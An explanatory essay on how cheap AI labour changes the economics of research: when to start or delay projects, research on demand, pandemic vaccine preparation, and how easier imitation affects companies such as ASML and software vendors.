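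Moderna settled on the design of its covid-19 vaccine in January 2020, two days after scientists in China published the genetic sequence of the virus. The United States authorised the vaccine in December. Making and testing it took nearly all of the eleven months in between, so a better designer would have made it available only slightly sooner.

Yet eleven months is very short for that work. The company overlapped trial phases that normally follow one another, the US government paid for doses before anyone knew whether they worked, and the regulator reviewed results as they came in. These measures required no new science, but researchers had already spent decades on the underlying technology, and the virus was spreading so fast that a trial with 30,000 volunteers produced a result within months. Researchers testing a drug for Alzheimer's disease can't count on getting results that quickly.

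Automated laboratories speed up the experiments themselves. In July 2025 Milad Abolhasani's group at North Carolina State University described a robotic system for developing new materials. Earlier systems mixed the ingredients, waited for the reaction to finish and took a measurement. The new one keeps changing the mixture as it flows through a tube and measures it every half second, which yields at least ten times as much data in the same time.

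In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported on a laboratory in which GPT-5 planned the experiments and robots carried them out. The aim was to find a cheaper recipe for making proteins outside living cells. The system tested more than 36,000 mixtures in six rounds and cut the cost of a gram of protein by 40% compared with the best earlier recipe.

The argument that cheap cognitive labour makes research worthless depends on this kind of progress. With labour 100 times cheaper, a tenfold fall in the price of everything else cut the cost of repeating a $100 million project from $34 million to $4 million. Robots could plausibly achieve that tenfold fall for reactions that take minutes in a plastic dish and give machine-readable results. So far they have done little for experiments in which a mouse has to grow old. Even in Ginkgo's laboratory, the robots mainly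 ran more tests at once, and the AI still could not learn from a round until it ended.

### Amodei's case for a century of biology in a decade

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made the best-known argument that AI could greatly speed up even an experimental field. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicted that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of AI systems each smarter than a Nobel prize winner in most fields, would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. As well as analysing data, these systems would choose the questions, design the experiments and tell people or robots how to carry them out.

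Amodei accepts that biological processes in cells and animals run at a fixed speed, but argues that much of biology's progress comes from a small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, that let scientists measure or change living things in new ways, such as CRISPR gene editing, cheap genome sequencing and mRNA vaccines. Amodei thinks AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, for several reasons. The same few people tend to make them repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or equipment. Many came from small, poorly funded projects. Some could have come much earlier. Scientists had known about parts of the CRISPR system in bacteria since the 1980s, but took about 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Most of these discoveries also don't depend on each other, so millions of AI systems could pursue many at once.

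Today's limits on experiments may not be fixed, because cognitive labour can produce tools that ease them. If a new tool makes a measurement a thousand times cheaper, as happened with genome sequencing, researchers can afford to run more experiments. There is a first sign that AI can help invent such tools. The Economist reports that Amodei announced in September 2026 that Anthropic had used Claude to discover a potential successor to CRISPR.

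However, the historical examples may understate the resources that famous discoveries required, because people forget the thousands of small projects that led nowhere. Someone looking for a use for CRISPR in 1990 would have lacked many of the genome sequences that later helped scientists understand what it does in bacteria. Better thinking would surely have shortened the 25 years, but it is hard to tell by how much.

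For medicines, the prediction also depends on clinical trials. At the median durations that Wong and colleagues found, a drug that enters phase 1 at the start of the decade finishes phase 3 more than eight years later. At that pace, only one generation of drugs could complete trials within the decade, however many the AI designed, because a second generation based on the results of those trials would not finish in time.

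Amodei replies that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so it takes a great many patients to detect the benefit. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the effect. If a drug worked twice as well, a trial of 400 patients could shrink to 100, and hospitals could recruit them much sooner. Very effective drugs also get faster approval. But a more effective drug doesn't shorten the time it takes to observe each patient, or to discover a side effect that appears only after five years or in one patient in 10,000.

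The prediction is therefore more plausible for knowledge of biology than for approved treatments, and more plausible for treatments for infections and fast-growing cancers than for ageing or dementia. Regulators could narrow the gap by accepting early signs in the blood instead of waiting for the disease to progress. But to know which signs to trust, researchers first have to follow patients for years and see who gets ill.

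## Doing research now, later or on demand

If doctors will need a ten-year study of patients in 2036, someone has to start it now. Much other research can wait, and if thinking gets cheaper every year, a funder who waits will pay less for the same result. The usual argument for waiting comes from a calculation about when to launch a starship.

### The starship calculation

A ship that leaves for another star today may arrive after a faster ship that leaves later. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, calls this an incentive trap, because travellers could keep putting off the journey. Kennedy worked out when they should leave for Barnard's Star, six light years away.

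In a calculation on Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar flight, the trip takes 12,000 years at 150 kilometres a second. If the achievable speed doubles every century, travellers who wait 690 years can make the trip in 100 years and arrive 790 years from now. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes Kennedy as saying that the best time to leave is in about 635 years. The trip then takes 145 years, so the travellers arrive after 780 years, 10 years sooner than if they had waited the full 690.

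Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, gives the general formula. If the trip takes *τ*₀ years at today's speed, and speed doubles every *h* years, a ship that leaves in *t* years arrives after

*t* + *τ*₀/2^(*t*/*h*)

years. This total is smallest if the ship leaves when the trip takes *h*/ln 2 years, or 1.44 doubling times. Heller estimates from two centuries of speed records that top speeds double every 15 years. At that rate, nobody can arrive sooner by waiting if the trip already takes less than about 22 years.

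In 1999, Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues at the University of Arizona applied the same reasoning to computers in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*. The computing power that a given sum could buy was doubling every 18 months. The astronomers calculated that any job of less than 26 months should start at once. Someone with a 41-month job could wait a year, buy a better computer and finish three months sooner than by starting immediately.

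Some AI safety researchers now make this calculation for projects that need a lot of engineering. If coding takes half as long every year, a project that needs a year of coding today will need only three months in two years. They suggest writing such ideas down and building them later, unless there is a clear reason to build them now. Waiting saves effort, but it wouldn't produce the result sooner in this example, because by Heller's formula a project with less than 17 months of coding finishes earliest if it starts now.

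In *The Lazy Tyranny of the Wait Calculation*, published in his newsletter One Useful Thing, business school professor Ethan Mollick describes spending much of a decade building games and simulations to teach business skills. GPT-4 could then do a good part of this from written instructions. "We could have waited," Mollick writes, but he adds that without the earlier work his team would not have known what to ask the AI for.

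Unlike a starship, which can't change its engine on the way, a research project can often change its tools. One of Mollick's readers points out that a project under way can switch to each new AI model and keep its data, tests and understanding of the problem. Suppose a project needs three years of coding at today's speed, and that speed doubles every year. If the team had to keep the tools it started with, it would finish soonest by waiting 13 months to start, and would be done 30 months from now. If it could change tools along the way, it would finish soonest by starting now, and would be done in less than 20 months.

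Projects differ in how much later progress they can use. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a company that can fully deploy an AI system now, run a small pilot first, or wait. In one example, which uses invented numbers, AI is expected to become 80% better by the next period. Deploying now loses money if the system can absorb only a fifth of that improvement, but is worth more than piloting or waiting if it can absorb four fifths. Something similar should hold for a laboratory, which can replace the AI that analyses its data much more easily than it can rebuild a half-finished instrument.

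### When to pay for a result

The starship calculation finds the earliest arrival. A funder also cares about cost, and may accept a later result if it is much cheaper.

Suppose a result yields *v* dollars a year for ever, starting as soon as someone pays for the research. The interest rate is *r*. The research costs *C*₀ today, and its cost falls at the continuous rate *g*. If the funder starts after *t* years, the project's net present value, which is its benefits minus its cost in today's money, is

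e^(−*rt*) × (*v*/*r* − *C*₀e^(−*gt*)).

Waiting a little longer loses income at the rate *v*. It saves interest on the money not yet spent, *rC*, and the fall in the cost itself, *gC*, where *C* is the cost at that moment. The funder should therefore wait while (*r* + *g*)*C* is larger than *v*, and start once

*C* ≤ *v*/(*r* + *g*).

If a result yields $10 million a year and the interest rate is 5%, the income has a present value of $200 million. The research costs $100 million now, and that cost halves every year, which makes *g* about 0.69. The funder should start when the cost has fallen to 10/0.74, or $13.5 million. Waiting the 2.9 years this takes raises the net present value from $100 million to $161 million.

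Labour makes up about two thirds of research spending, so it is more realistic to assume that only that part gets cheaper. If the remaining third pays for experiments whose price stays the same, it is best to start after 2.6 years. The project then costs $45 million and has a net present value of $137 million. The wait is slightly shorter because each further year saves less.

| Start | Cost if all of it halves yearly, $ million | Net present value | Cost if one third is fixed | Net present value |
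|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| In 1 year | 50 | 143 | 67 | 127 |
| In 2 years | 25 | 158 | 50 | 136 |
| In 3 years | 12.5 | 161 | 42 | 136 |
| In 5 years | 3 | 153 | 35 | 128 |
| In 10 years | 0.1 | 121 | 33 | 101 |

Most of the gain comes in the first two years, and after that the exact start date matters little. A funder who starts a year too early or too late loses less than $4 million.

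Faster progress can shorten the best wait. If the whole cost fell 13-fold a year, like the price of reaching a given AI benchmark score, the best wait would be only 1.3 years, because the cost would soon be so small that further falls wouldn't be worth waiting for. The longest wait that any steady rate of decline can justify in this example is 4.6 years, at a decline of about 15% a year.

Forecasts of progress can be wrong. Kennedy considers it irrational to stay at home for fear of being overtaken by a faster ship, partly because growth may change, in which case leaving earlier may turn out better. The case for waiting is stronger in the research example. If the funder waits 2.9 years and the cost hasn't fallen at all, the net present value is $87 million instead of $100 million, a loss of $13 million against a possible gain of $61 million.

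### Why waiting makes research worth more

In this example, the prospect of cheap cognitive labour raises the value of the project. A funder who goes ahead now still earns $100 million after costs, but gives up another $61 million. The money therefore buys something of value, but at a bad price.

Falling costs also make some projects worth doing later that nobody should start today. If research on the same result cost $300 million, it would lose $100 million now. With the cost halving every year, the best plan is to start in about four and a half years, which makes the project worth $149 million. If many such projects exist, more research becomes worth funding as thinking gets cheaper.

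The higher a project's return, the less there is to gain by waiting. Jones estimates that society gets back at least $5 for every dollar of research. At $5, a $100 million project brings benefits worth $500 million. If the benefits arrive as a steady income and the whole cost halves every year, the best wait is about 19 months, which raises the net present value by only 8%, from $400 million to $431 million. That is a small gain for the risk a government would take by postponing all its research for a few years.

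All of this assumes that the result earns the same income whenever it arrives. A company can't count on that, because cheap research may also help its competitors.

### Rivals and urgent needs

If a rival might finish first, the company risks losing the whole project each year it waits. Suppose the rival has roughly a one in five chance each year of getting the result and taking the market, and the company is safe once it has the result. If the whole cost halves every year, the best wait falls from 2.9 years to 11 months, and the project is worth $117 million. If the rival's chance is about one in two, the company should start at once. The risk will probably also grow over time, because the falling cost that makes waiting worthwhile also makes it easier for others to enter.

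Researchers who are beaten to a result can lose less credit than they expect. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studied teams that worked out the same protein structures, using a shared database to see who finished first. The losing teams were less likely to publish in a top journal and received 21% fewer citations. Scientists expected 59% fewer, according to Kellogg Insight (2025), a business school magazine. In the most competitive races, they submitted their structures two months sooner than for less contested proteins, and the quality was significantly lower. If fear of rivals already makes academics hurry too much, they could wait somewhat more often than they think.

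The rule assumes that a result is equally useful every year, but some results are useful only for a while. For example, a way to keep an ageing power plant safe until its replacement opens might save $80 million a year for the next three years and nothing afterwards. If the research costs $100 million now and half that in a year, the result is worth a net $123 million if the research starts now and $97 million if it starts in a year. In total the result is worth only slightly more than the one that yields $10 million a year for ever, but a year's delay loses $80 million instead of $10 million.

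Research on software security flaws is like this too. A fix is worth most before attackers find the flaw, and may be worth almost nothing once everyone has replaced the program.

### What early work can reveal

Funders rarely know in advance how hard a problem is. In *Investments of Uncertain Cost*, Pindyck (1992) distinguishes this uncertainty, which only doing the work can resolve, from uncertainty about prices, which change whether or not the work has started.

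In Pindyck's example of a hard-to-predict project, the first phase costs $1 million and has an even chance of finishing the job. If it doesn't, a second phase costs another $4 million. The result is worth $2.8 million. Always finishing the project would cost $3 million on average, more than the result is worth. But the company can stop after the first phase if the second turns out to be necessary. With that option, it pays $1 million for an even chance of $2.8 million, an expected profit of $0.4 million, so it should start the project.

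When prices are uncertain, Pindyck reaches the opposite conclusion, that waiting can be better. For example, a project might cost $3 million now and either $2 million or $4 million next year, with equal probability. If the result is worth $3.2 million, starting now earns $0.2 million. Waiting, and going ahead only if the price falls, earns an average of $0.6 million.

Research with AI involves both kinds of uncertainty, and the price of thinking is mostly expected to fall. Suppose that both phases of Pindyck's first project will cost half as much next year. Doing the first phase now, and the second next year if necessary, has an expected profit of $0.8 million. Waiting a year to start has an expected profit of $1.3 million. Delaying even the exploratory work is therefore more profitable, unless having the result a year earlier is worth more than $1 million.

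This changes if the first phase is an experiment whose price won't fall. Waiting then earns $0.8 million, the same as starting now, but starting now may deliver the result a year sooner. A laboratory that expects thinking to become cheap would do well to run its cheap, decisive experiments early and leave the long analysis for later. The battery engineer from earlier might test a handful of cells this year to see whether a type of additive works at all, then use a future AI to search for the best version.

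Early work can also prepare people to use better tools. In Tewari's model, a pilot earns nothing by itself, but the company learns how to organise its data, judge the AI's output and handle exceptions. The pilot is better than waiting only if these lessons are worth more than it costs. Lessons that apply to only one AI model may be out of date before the company can use them.

### If everyone waits

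The delay rule assumes that costs fall whatever the funder does. That is reasonable for one laboratory, but a reader of Centauri Dreams points out that if every computer buyer had waited for next year's machine, the industry would have had no sales to pay for developing it. In 1982 the reader had run a calculation for a year on a $100,000 computer that a $400 home computer could later do in under two hours. The early run was still useful, because the reader learned things from writing and testing the program that they would not have learned by waiting.

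AI progress likewise depends on people who don't wait, both those who do the research that makes the next model cheaper and those who buy the current one. A funder who waits a few years relies on others to keep spending.

Delaying a project also delays any research that depends on it. If a project and three others that need its result would each yield $10 million a year, delaying the first by a year costs up to $40 million instead of $10 million. The cost is lower if it would be better to delay the other three anyway. It is likely to be highest in basic research, where one new way of measuring something may let researchers study many new questions, though nobody can predict which projects will have this effect.

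An essay from the Global Priorities Project applies similar reasoning to work on existential risks, dangers that could end humanity or ruin its future. For the coming decade, it prioritises choosing a direction, improving researchers' own abilities and helping the field grow, since these make later work more productive. If AI takes over much of that later work, choosing a direction could become even more valuable, because it would guide far more research. Training people for work that AI will soon do would become less valuable.

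### Unfinished research as guidance for AI

*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, posted on the forum LessWrong in spring 2025, argues against waiting even where waiting seems to make most sense, on research that people couldn't finish before AI takes over the work. It discusses alignment research, which tries to ensure that AI systems do what people intend. Some of this research has quick uses, such as methods for monitoring today's models, but other parts, such as the theory of how an ideal agent should make decisions, might take people decades to turn into anything practical.

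According to the post, partial progress on the slow parts is still valuable because people could hand it to AI researchers when they arrive. A half-developed theory lets people tell an AI what to work on and what would count as success. Without one, they would have to rely more on the AI's judgement about which directions are promising. The argument depends on how much people understand about a line of research by the time they hand it over, not on AI arriving late.

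Comments below the post raise several objections. One reader accepts that some thought is better than none, but guesses that short timelines still make such work about ten times less useful. Theory with no immediate application takes time away from monitoring existing systems and from policy work. Current theories may also be misguided, and passing them on could entrench bad ideas. The same reader suspects motivated reasoning, since people who have spent years on long-term theory will welcome an argument for continuing.

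Others ask whether anyone would tell the AI to continue the work. One commenter expects the leaders of AI companies to decide what most AI researchers work on, so an agenda they don't respect would make no progress. Another replies that outsiders can use nearly the best models themselves as long as at least one leading company sells access. Outsiders could do this in 2025, but companies might stop selling their strongest models or keep most of their computing power for their own research. Another objection is that people may not be able to trust the AI with the work.

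Unfinished theory does compete with more urgent work, as the objection about lost time holds, but that doesn't determine how much of each to do. The first month on a neglected question may produce a clear problem and a test for solutions, while the fiftieth mostly adds detail that an AI could supply later. The factor of ten is one person's guess, and the real figure presumably differs greatly between early and late work. Hong and colleagues found that current models do better on clearly defined work than on tasks that need judgement, so for now it makes sense for people to define the problem and put off the long calculations. The advantage of having people define the problem will shrink if AI also becomes better at choosing questions.

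One commenter extends the argument to research on ageing. Much of this research measures changes that take years, and the more of these measurements exist, the more an AI will have to work with. That is a reason for humans to continue, although some people think it pointless because AI will solve the problem. The case is stronger than the one for unfinished theory, because an AI can redo a wrong theory in a week but can't take blood samples from people as they were in 2026.

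### Research on demand

Gans takes the idea of waiting further. At present, academics choose a problem that might matter to someone, spend months or years on it, and publish a paper in case anybody needs it. Gans calls this "presearch", because it happens before anyone has a use for the answer. Most of the resulting knowledge is never used. If an AI could answer a question as soon as it came up, people could wait until they had a use for the answer before doing the research.

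Gans had tried this with an old idea about whether financial markets would still reflect all available information if traders could come back from the future. After half an hour's discussion, OpenAI's o1-pro produced a model and a proof in five minutes. The draft of a short paper was essentially finished within an hour, and *Economics Letters* accepted it after one round of review. Nobody needed the answer urgently, so the example provides little evidence about demand, but it shows how quickly AI could already produce a modest piece of theory.

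The choice between the two ways of working comes down to a simple comparison. Ignoring interest, research ahead of need is worth its cost if

*C*_now < *q* × (*C*_later + *D*),

where *C*_now is its cost today, *C*_later is its cost when the need arises, *q* is the probability that anyone will ever need it, and *D* is the damage while people wait for the answer.

For much desk research, the amount worth paying to have results in advance is becoming tiny. If a paper costs $10,000 today, has a one in ten chance of ever being useful, and would later cost $10 plus $100 for a day's delay, having it in advance is worth only $11, a tenth of $110. Buying it today would be a poor investment even if its findings were correct.

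Gans has since reported problems with working this way. According to a summary of Gans (2026), *Reflections on Vibe Researching*, a year of AI-led research produced many working papers but also subtle errors, such as wrong assumptions about what each player in a game knows and claims more general than the model supported. Weak ideas also became finished papers, because the work never got hard enough to make anyone stop and reconsider. Newer AI models make fewer mathematical mistakes, and proof checkers can catch many of the rest. But an economist still has to judge whether an economic model's assumptions fit the market in question, and someone who needs an answer within the hour may not have time for that.

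Research done ahead of need may also change rather than disappear. *A Quest for AI Knowledge* (Gans, 2025) models AI that fills gaps between things people already know. In the model, scientists ignore the AI used by decision-makers when it is weak. When it is moderately capable, they choose less novel questions to keep their results within the AI's range. They clearly choose more novel questions only when it is very capable. The best use of early research is then to establish results far from existing knowledge and leave AI to fill the gaps on demand.

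AlphaFold already does research on demand by predicting protein structures, but only because it learned from structures that biologists had measured, often without knowing who would use them.

### What an epidemic requires in advance

Gans limits research on demand to cases where it is physically possible. An epidemic is a good test of that limit, because everybody needs the answer at once and the damage grows while they wait. If cases double every week, an outbreak becomes 16 times as large during a four-week wait.

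The 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa shows what can happen when experiments are put off until there is demand for the results. In 2005, scientists reported that an experimental vaccine developed in a Canadian government laboratory protected monkeys from the virus. Early safety trials in people did not begin until the autumn of 2014, after thousands had died, because previous outbreaks had been small and there was little prospect of profit. In July 2015, a trial in Guinea showed that the vaccine worked, but by then the epidemic was nearly over and had killed more than 11,000 people.

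A better designer couldn't have shortened this delay, because the design was already ten years old. Earlier safety trials would have saved some months, but they couldn't have shown that the vaccine prevents Ebola, because that takes a trial in people at risk of catching it. Some of the research has to wait for an outbreak, and the most anyone can do is finish the rest beforehand.

The response to covid-19 went better partly because more of that work was already done. In 2017, researchers studying the related virus that causes MERS published a way to hold its spike protein in the shape that the immune system needs to recognise. Moderna and Pfizer both used this method in their covid vaccines. MERS had infected only a few thousand people, so judged by demand at the time, the work was a minor success at best, but it later let Moderna choose its vaccine design in two days.

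An AI might have worked out the change to the spike protein in January 2020 without the earlier papers, though it would have had less evidence that the change works in animals. It would have helped most with designing the vaccine, which took two days.

The costs therefore compare very differently than they do for an economics paper. Suppose designing vaccines for one family of viruses and testing them for safety costs $100 million, and the family has a one in ten chance of ever causing a pandemic. If doing this work in advance would save six months in a pandemic, and those months would cost the world $10 billion, a small sum for a pandemic, then having it done in advance is worth about $1 billion. Making the design free would lower *C*_later by tens of millions of dollars and leave *D* almost unchanged.

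The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, aims to have a vaccine ready for use within 100 days of identifying a new threat. Its plan relies on prototype vaccines for the virus families most likely to cause outbreaks, which developers would adapt to the new virus. Cheap cognitive labour could supply designs for all of the roughly 25 families known to infect people. Laboratories would still have to make the vaccines and test them in animals and volunteers, without knowing which ones would be needed.

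## Profiting from results that others can cheaply reproduce

A company will pay for prototype vaccines, or any other research done before it is needed, only if it expects to earn the money back. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that earning it back is difficult because many people can use an invention at once and the inventor can't easily stop them.

### How companies earn back the cost of research

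The battery company from earlier could protect its additive in four main ways. A patent would let it stop others from using the additive for up to 20 years, in exchange for publishing how it works. The company could also keep the recipe secret, or use its head start to sell as many batteries as possible before anyone catches up. Finally, it could rely on things its rivals lack, such as a factory, a trusted brand or long contracts with car makers. Economists call these *complementary assets* because an invention earns more when combined with them.

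Cohen, Nelson and Walsh (2000), in *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets*, surveyed 1,478 American manufacturing laboratories in 1994 and found that companies tended to emphasise patents least among the ways to protect profits from inventions. Mezzanotti and Simcoe (2023), in *Innovation and Appropriability*, found that companies still rated patents on inventions below trade secrets, trademarks and copyrights in data from 2008 to 2015. Only 1.4% of companies obtained patents, but by their calculation these companies accounted for 87% of R&D investment, so most research takes place in companies that use patents alongside other protections.

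Cuntz, Fink and Stamm (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property*, report that a head start tends to matter most in electronics, while patents tend to matter most in the life sciences. A chip may be out of date within a few years anyway, but a drug can sell for decades, and a competent chemist can find out what is in it.

### What imitation used to cost

In 1981 Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner published the first measurements of what it costs to copy a product legally. They studied 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery companies in the north-eastern United States. Competitors had already imitated 34 of them, and the original companies estimated the figures for the rest. Mansfield reports in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that, on average, imitating a product cost about 65% as much as developing the original and took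 about 70% as long.

Imitation costs varied widely around these averages. For about half of the products, imitation cost either less than 40% or more than 90% of what the original had cost. For one product in seven, it cost at least as much as the original, often because the original company had know-how that its patents didn't reveal. Such tacit knowledge can protect a product even after competitors have seen it.

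Patents gave limited protection. Competitors imitated 60% of the successful patented products within four years. The companies estimated that a patent typically raised the cost of imitation by 11%, and by 30% for drugs. For two unpatented products, a patent would have made imitation cheaper by disclosing the secret.

Economists still cite the figure of two thirds, although it comes from a small, old sample. Besides research, Mansfield and colleagues counted everything else an imitator had to pay for before launch, including factory equipment, trial production and the start of marketing. Cheap cognitive labour would do little to reduce those other costs.

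### How cheap thinking weakens each protection

Suppose a product cost $100 million to develop and launch, $60 million of it for thinking and $40 million for tests, equipment and marketing. An imitator pays $65 million, of which $30 million is for thinking. If thinking becomes 100 times cheaper, the imitator pays only $35.3 million. But a company that develops such a product from scratch now pays $40.6 million, so the extra cost of being first falls from $35 million to $5.3 million. The owner of the old product has already spent the full $100 million, so cheap thinking hurts the owners of old results more than the companies that produce new ones.

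Cheap cognitive labour also shortens an innovator's head start over imitators. Suppose the product earns $50 million a year until an imitator arrives after three and a half years, having spent two of them on thinking. If that thinking becomes almost instant, the head start shrinks to a year and a half and brings in $75 million instead of $175 million. That would easily cover research that cost $41 million, but not research that cost $100 million. The head start shrinks less if the imitator has to repeat long trials.

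AI could either weaken or strengthen the protection that companies get from patents and secrecy. An AI can search for variants of an invention that a patent doesn't cover, though a drug variant would need its own trials. Cuntz and colleagues suggest that AI could make reverse engineering easier, which would make companies rely more on patents, but could also help them tailor products to each customer in ways that are harder to copy. Most patent offices don't accept a machine as an inventor, so a company that let AI do all its inventing might have to rely on secrecy, and other researchers would learn less from its work.

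Complementary assets, such as distribution and service, should keep their value better. David Teece argued in 1986 that they can sustain a company even when imitation becomes easier, as Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) recall in *The Customer Is the Builder*. Recent evidence from software supports this. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that as AI made coding more productive, the number of new apps rose moderately across four marketplaces, but total use did not increase. They estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of only 0.25. AI may make it easier for a rival to launch a product, but the rival still has to find customers.

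### When faster innovation discourages ambitious research

A rival can also destroy a product's profit by inventing something better. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026; first posted in April) models how this threat affects the kind of research companies choose. In the model, innovations come from combining existing ideas. Combining ideas from distant fields is less likely to succeed than combining similar ones, but brings a larger improvement if it does. AI makes every combination easier, especially distant ones.

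Whoever succeeds has a monopoly until the next innovation takes over the market. If the monopoly earns *Π* a year, the interest rate is *r* and innovations arrive at an average rate of *H* a year, the monopoly is worth

*V* = *Π*/(*r* + *H*).

At an interest rate of 5%, a monopoly that earns $10 million a year is worth $100 million if the next innovation arrives after an average of 20 years, $40 million if it arrives after five, and $18 million if it arrives after two.

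By itself, this doesn't discourage ambition, because it reduces the reward for every project in the same proportion. The discouragement comes from another assumption, that an ambitious success opens up more opportunities for other researchers. These attract competitors, who replace the winner sooner. Companies choose the distance between ideas at which

*h* − *s* = (*u*/*e*) × *H*/(*r* + *H*).

For a small increase in distance, *h* is the proportional gain in the quality of the innovation, *s* is the proportional fall in the chance of success, and *u* is the proportional increase in opportunities for whoever comes next. The number *e* measures how much researchers hinder each other. If *e* is low, new opportunities attract many more competitors.

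AI lowers *s*, which encourages ambition, but it also raises *H*. More automation makes companies less ambitious if *s* falls by less than the right-hand side rises, with distance held fixed and after new competitors have entered. If ambitious results create no extra opportunities for rivals, *u* is zero and more automation never makes companies less ambitious.

In the main simulation, AI costs a fifth as much as human labour, and companies become more ambitious until AI does about 80% of research tasks. In another simulation, distant combinations are more valuable but competitors also enter more readily, and ambition peaks when AI does about 25% of the tasks. Knowledge growth in that simulation keeps speeding up until AI does about 70% of the tasks, because smaller advances arrive more often, and then it slows.

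Bazzichi and colleagues chose these parameters instead of estimating them from data, so the simulations show that a reversal is possible but can't predict when it would happen. The model also assumes that each innovation takes the whole market from the last one. That may be true of simple apps, but replacing an established maker of complex machines is much harder.

### What a rival could copy from ASML

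ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, has decades of research to protect. Its most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Each contains over 100,000 components that all need perfect calibration, according to Hacker in *How ASML took over the world*.

In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce told ASML that it suspected one of these machines had reached China. ASML denied it, and nobody had published evidence when Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026) wrote *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China*. They conclude that a rival with a machine could discover some design choices and learn about its parts faster. But the rival could not get from it everything ASML has learned from trial and error, nor ASML's relationships with suppliers or ability to maintain the machines.

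Unlimited AI engineers would help a rival with some of this. The table shows what they could plausibly do and what the rival would still lack.

| What ASML has | What AI engineers could do | What the rival would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Patents and published research | Read all of it and look for ways around the patents | Details ASML never published |
| The design of the machine | Infer much of it from parts and simulate alternatives | Tests showing that the parts work together |
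| Process data | Analyse whatever data the rival has | Decades of feedback from production lines |
| Tacit knowledge | Turn what experienced engineers can explain into instructions | Skills those engineers can't put into words |
| Equipment and suppliers | Design substitute parts | Optics from Zeiss, lasers from Trumpf, or workshops that can match them |
| Customers | Adapt the design to a factory's needs | Machines already in use, a service network and a record of reliability |

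A company can lose tacit knowledge when its engineers change jobs. Lidovky.cz's *Čína staví vlastní litografy, bez nichž nevznikne žádný čip* describes a working prototype of a Chinese lithography machine, which Reuters first reported. The team that built it used parts from older ASML machines and included former ASML engineers, recruited with bonuses of 3 million to 5 million yuan. China aims to make working chips with the prototype in 2028.

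A working prototype is still a long way from a machine chipmakers can rely on. ASML delivered its first EUV production system in 2013, but chipmakers didn't use the technology for high-volume production until 2019.

In 2012 ASML's customers Intel, TSMC and Samsung also promised it €1.38 billion for research over five years and paid another €3.85 billion for 23% of its shares. A new rival would have to persuade chipmakers to risk their production on an unproven machine. This is easier in China, where export controls keep chipmakers from buying ASML's best machines. Lidovky.cz argues that a competitor with a protected market, state money and enough time can catch up with even a monopoly this strong.

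ASML could use cheap AI engineers too, and they would have much better data to work with. They could make its private data and customer feedback more valuable, even as its published designs became easier to imitate. ASML has told investors that its EUV machines are sold out through 2028, according to Sirois (2026) in *Chinese Competitors Aren't Eroding ASML's EUV Core Monopoly*, so rivals are not limiting its sales for now.

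### Software companies and the market scare of 2026

Software should be much easier to copy than a lithography machine, and in early 2026 investors seemed to agree. On 2 February Anthropic announced an add-on for its Claude Cowork software that could review contracts and draft confidentiality agreements. Technology companies lost $285 billion of market value within 24 hours, according to *Wall Street is convinced AI will kill SaaS* (Kahn, 2026). The main index of US software stocks fell by more than 26% from late January to April. *US software stocks hit 2026 highs as AI disruption fears fade* (Sunil, 2026) attributes this partly to the fear that businesses would use AI to build their own versions of programs they had been paying for.

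According to *What happened to software stocks after the AI-driven “SaaSpocalypse”?* (2026), an analysis by the British investment platform Hargreaves Lansdown, shares in the average S&P 500 software company had fallen 27% by 10 April, then recovered about 94% of the loss. But the recovery came mainly from higher profit forecasts. At the start of the year, investors paid $26.60 for each dollar of profit a typical software company was expected to earn over the next year. By autumn they paid about $16.80, less than in April.

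If profits go to shareholders and grow at a steady rate *g*, the price per dollar of profit is 1/(*r* + *H* − *g*), where *r* is the return investors demand and *H* is now the yearly risk that a competitor wipes the profits out. A fall in this price from $26.60 to $16.80 means that *r* + *H* − *g* rose from 3.8% to 6%. An increase of 2.2 percentage points in the yearly risk would explain this, but so would an equal fall in the growth rate or an equal rise in the return investors demand.

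Slower growth is a plausible explanation even if nobody copies any software. Many vendors charge for each employee who uses their product, so they sell fewer licences if AI lets their customers employ fewer people. In The Spokesman-Review's *US software stocks rebound, seeking to loosen AI's grip*, analysts at Bank of America doubt that Salesforce's business model will recover, but consider ServiceNow too entrenched in its customers' operations to be easily challenged. The cost of running AI features may also reduce software companies' profits.

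Share prices can also fall for reasons unrelated to imitation. In November investors sold chip stocks, although nobody had found a cheap way to copy a chip factory. They sold partly because they feared a political backlash against data centres after the US midterm elections. *أسهم شركات البرمجيات تنجو من تراجع الذكاء الاصطناعي* (هيربرت, 2026), a Financial Times article in Arabic translation, reports that by the end of the month both software and chip stocks were slightly down for the year, but software stocks had done better.

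The differences between software companies are more informative. Herbert reports that shares in CrowdStrike, a security company, had risen by 72% since January, while shares in Salesforce and Adobe had each fallen by more than 30% and those in Intuit, which sells tax and accounting software, had fallen by 58%. Hargreaves Lansdown finds that companies did well if they had their own data, deep knowledge of their customers or a position protected by regulation, and badly if they offered little more than a good interface or a task an AI agent could soon do. We would expect this pattern if complementary assets protect profits, but security companies also gained because AI-assisted attacks increased demand for their products.

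Customers' purchases are more direct evidence of whether they are replacing software. Malo and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey from May and June 2026 in which 32% of 1,719 respondents said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build what it needed with AI. Yet purchased software's share of US investment has grown. AI may reduce the cost of writing a replacement more than the cost of checking and maintaining it. Still, a customer can get a discount just by threatening to build one, as in CitriniResearch's scenario.

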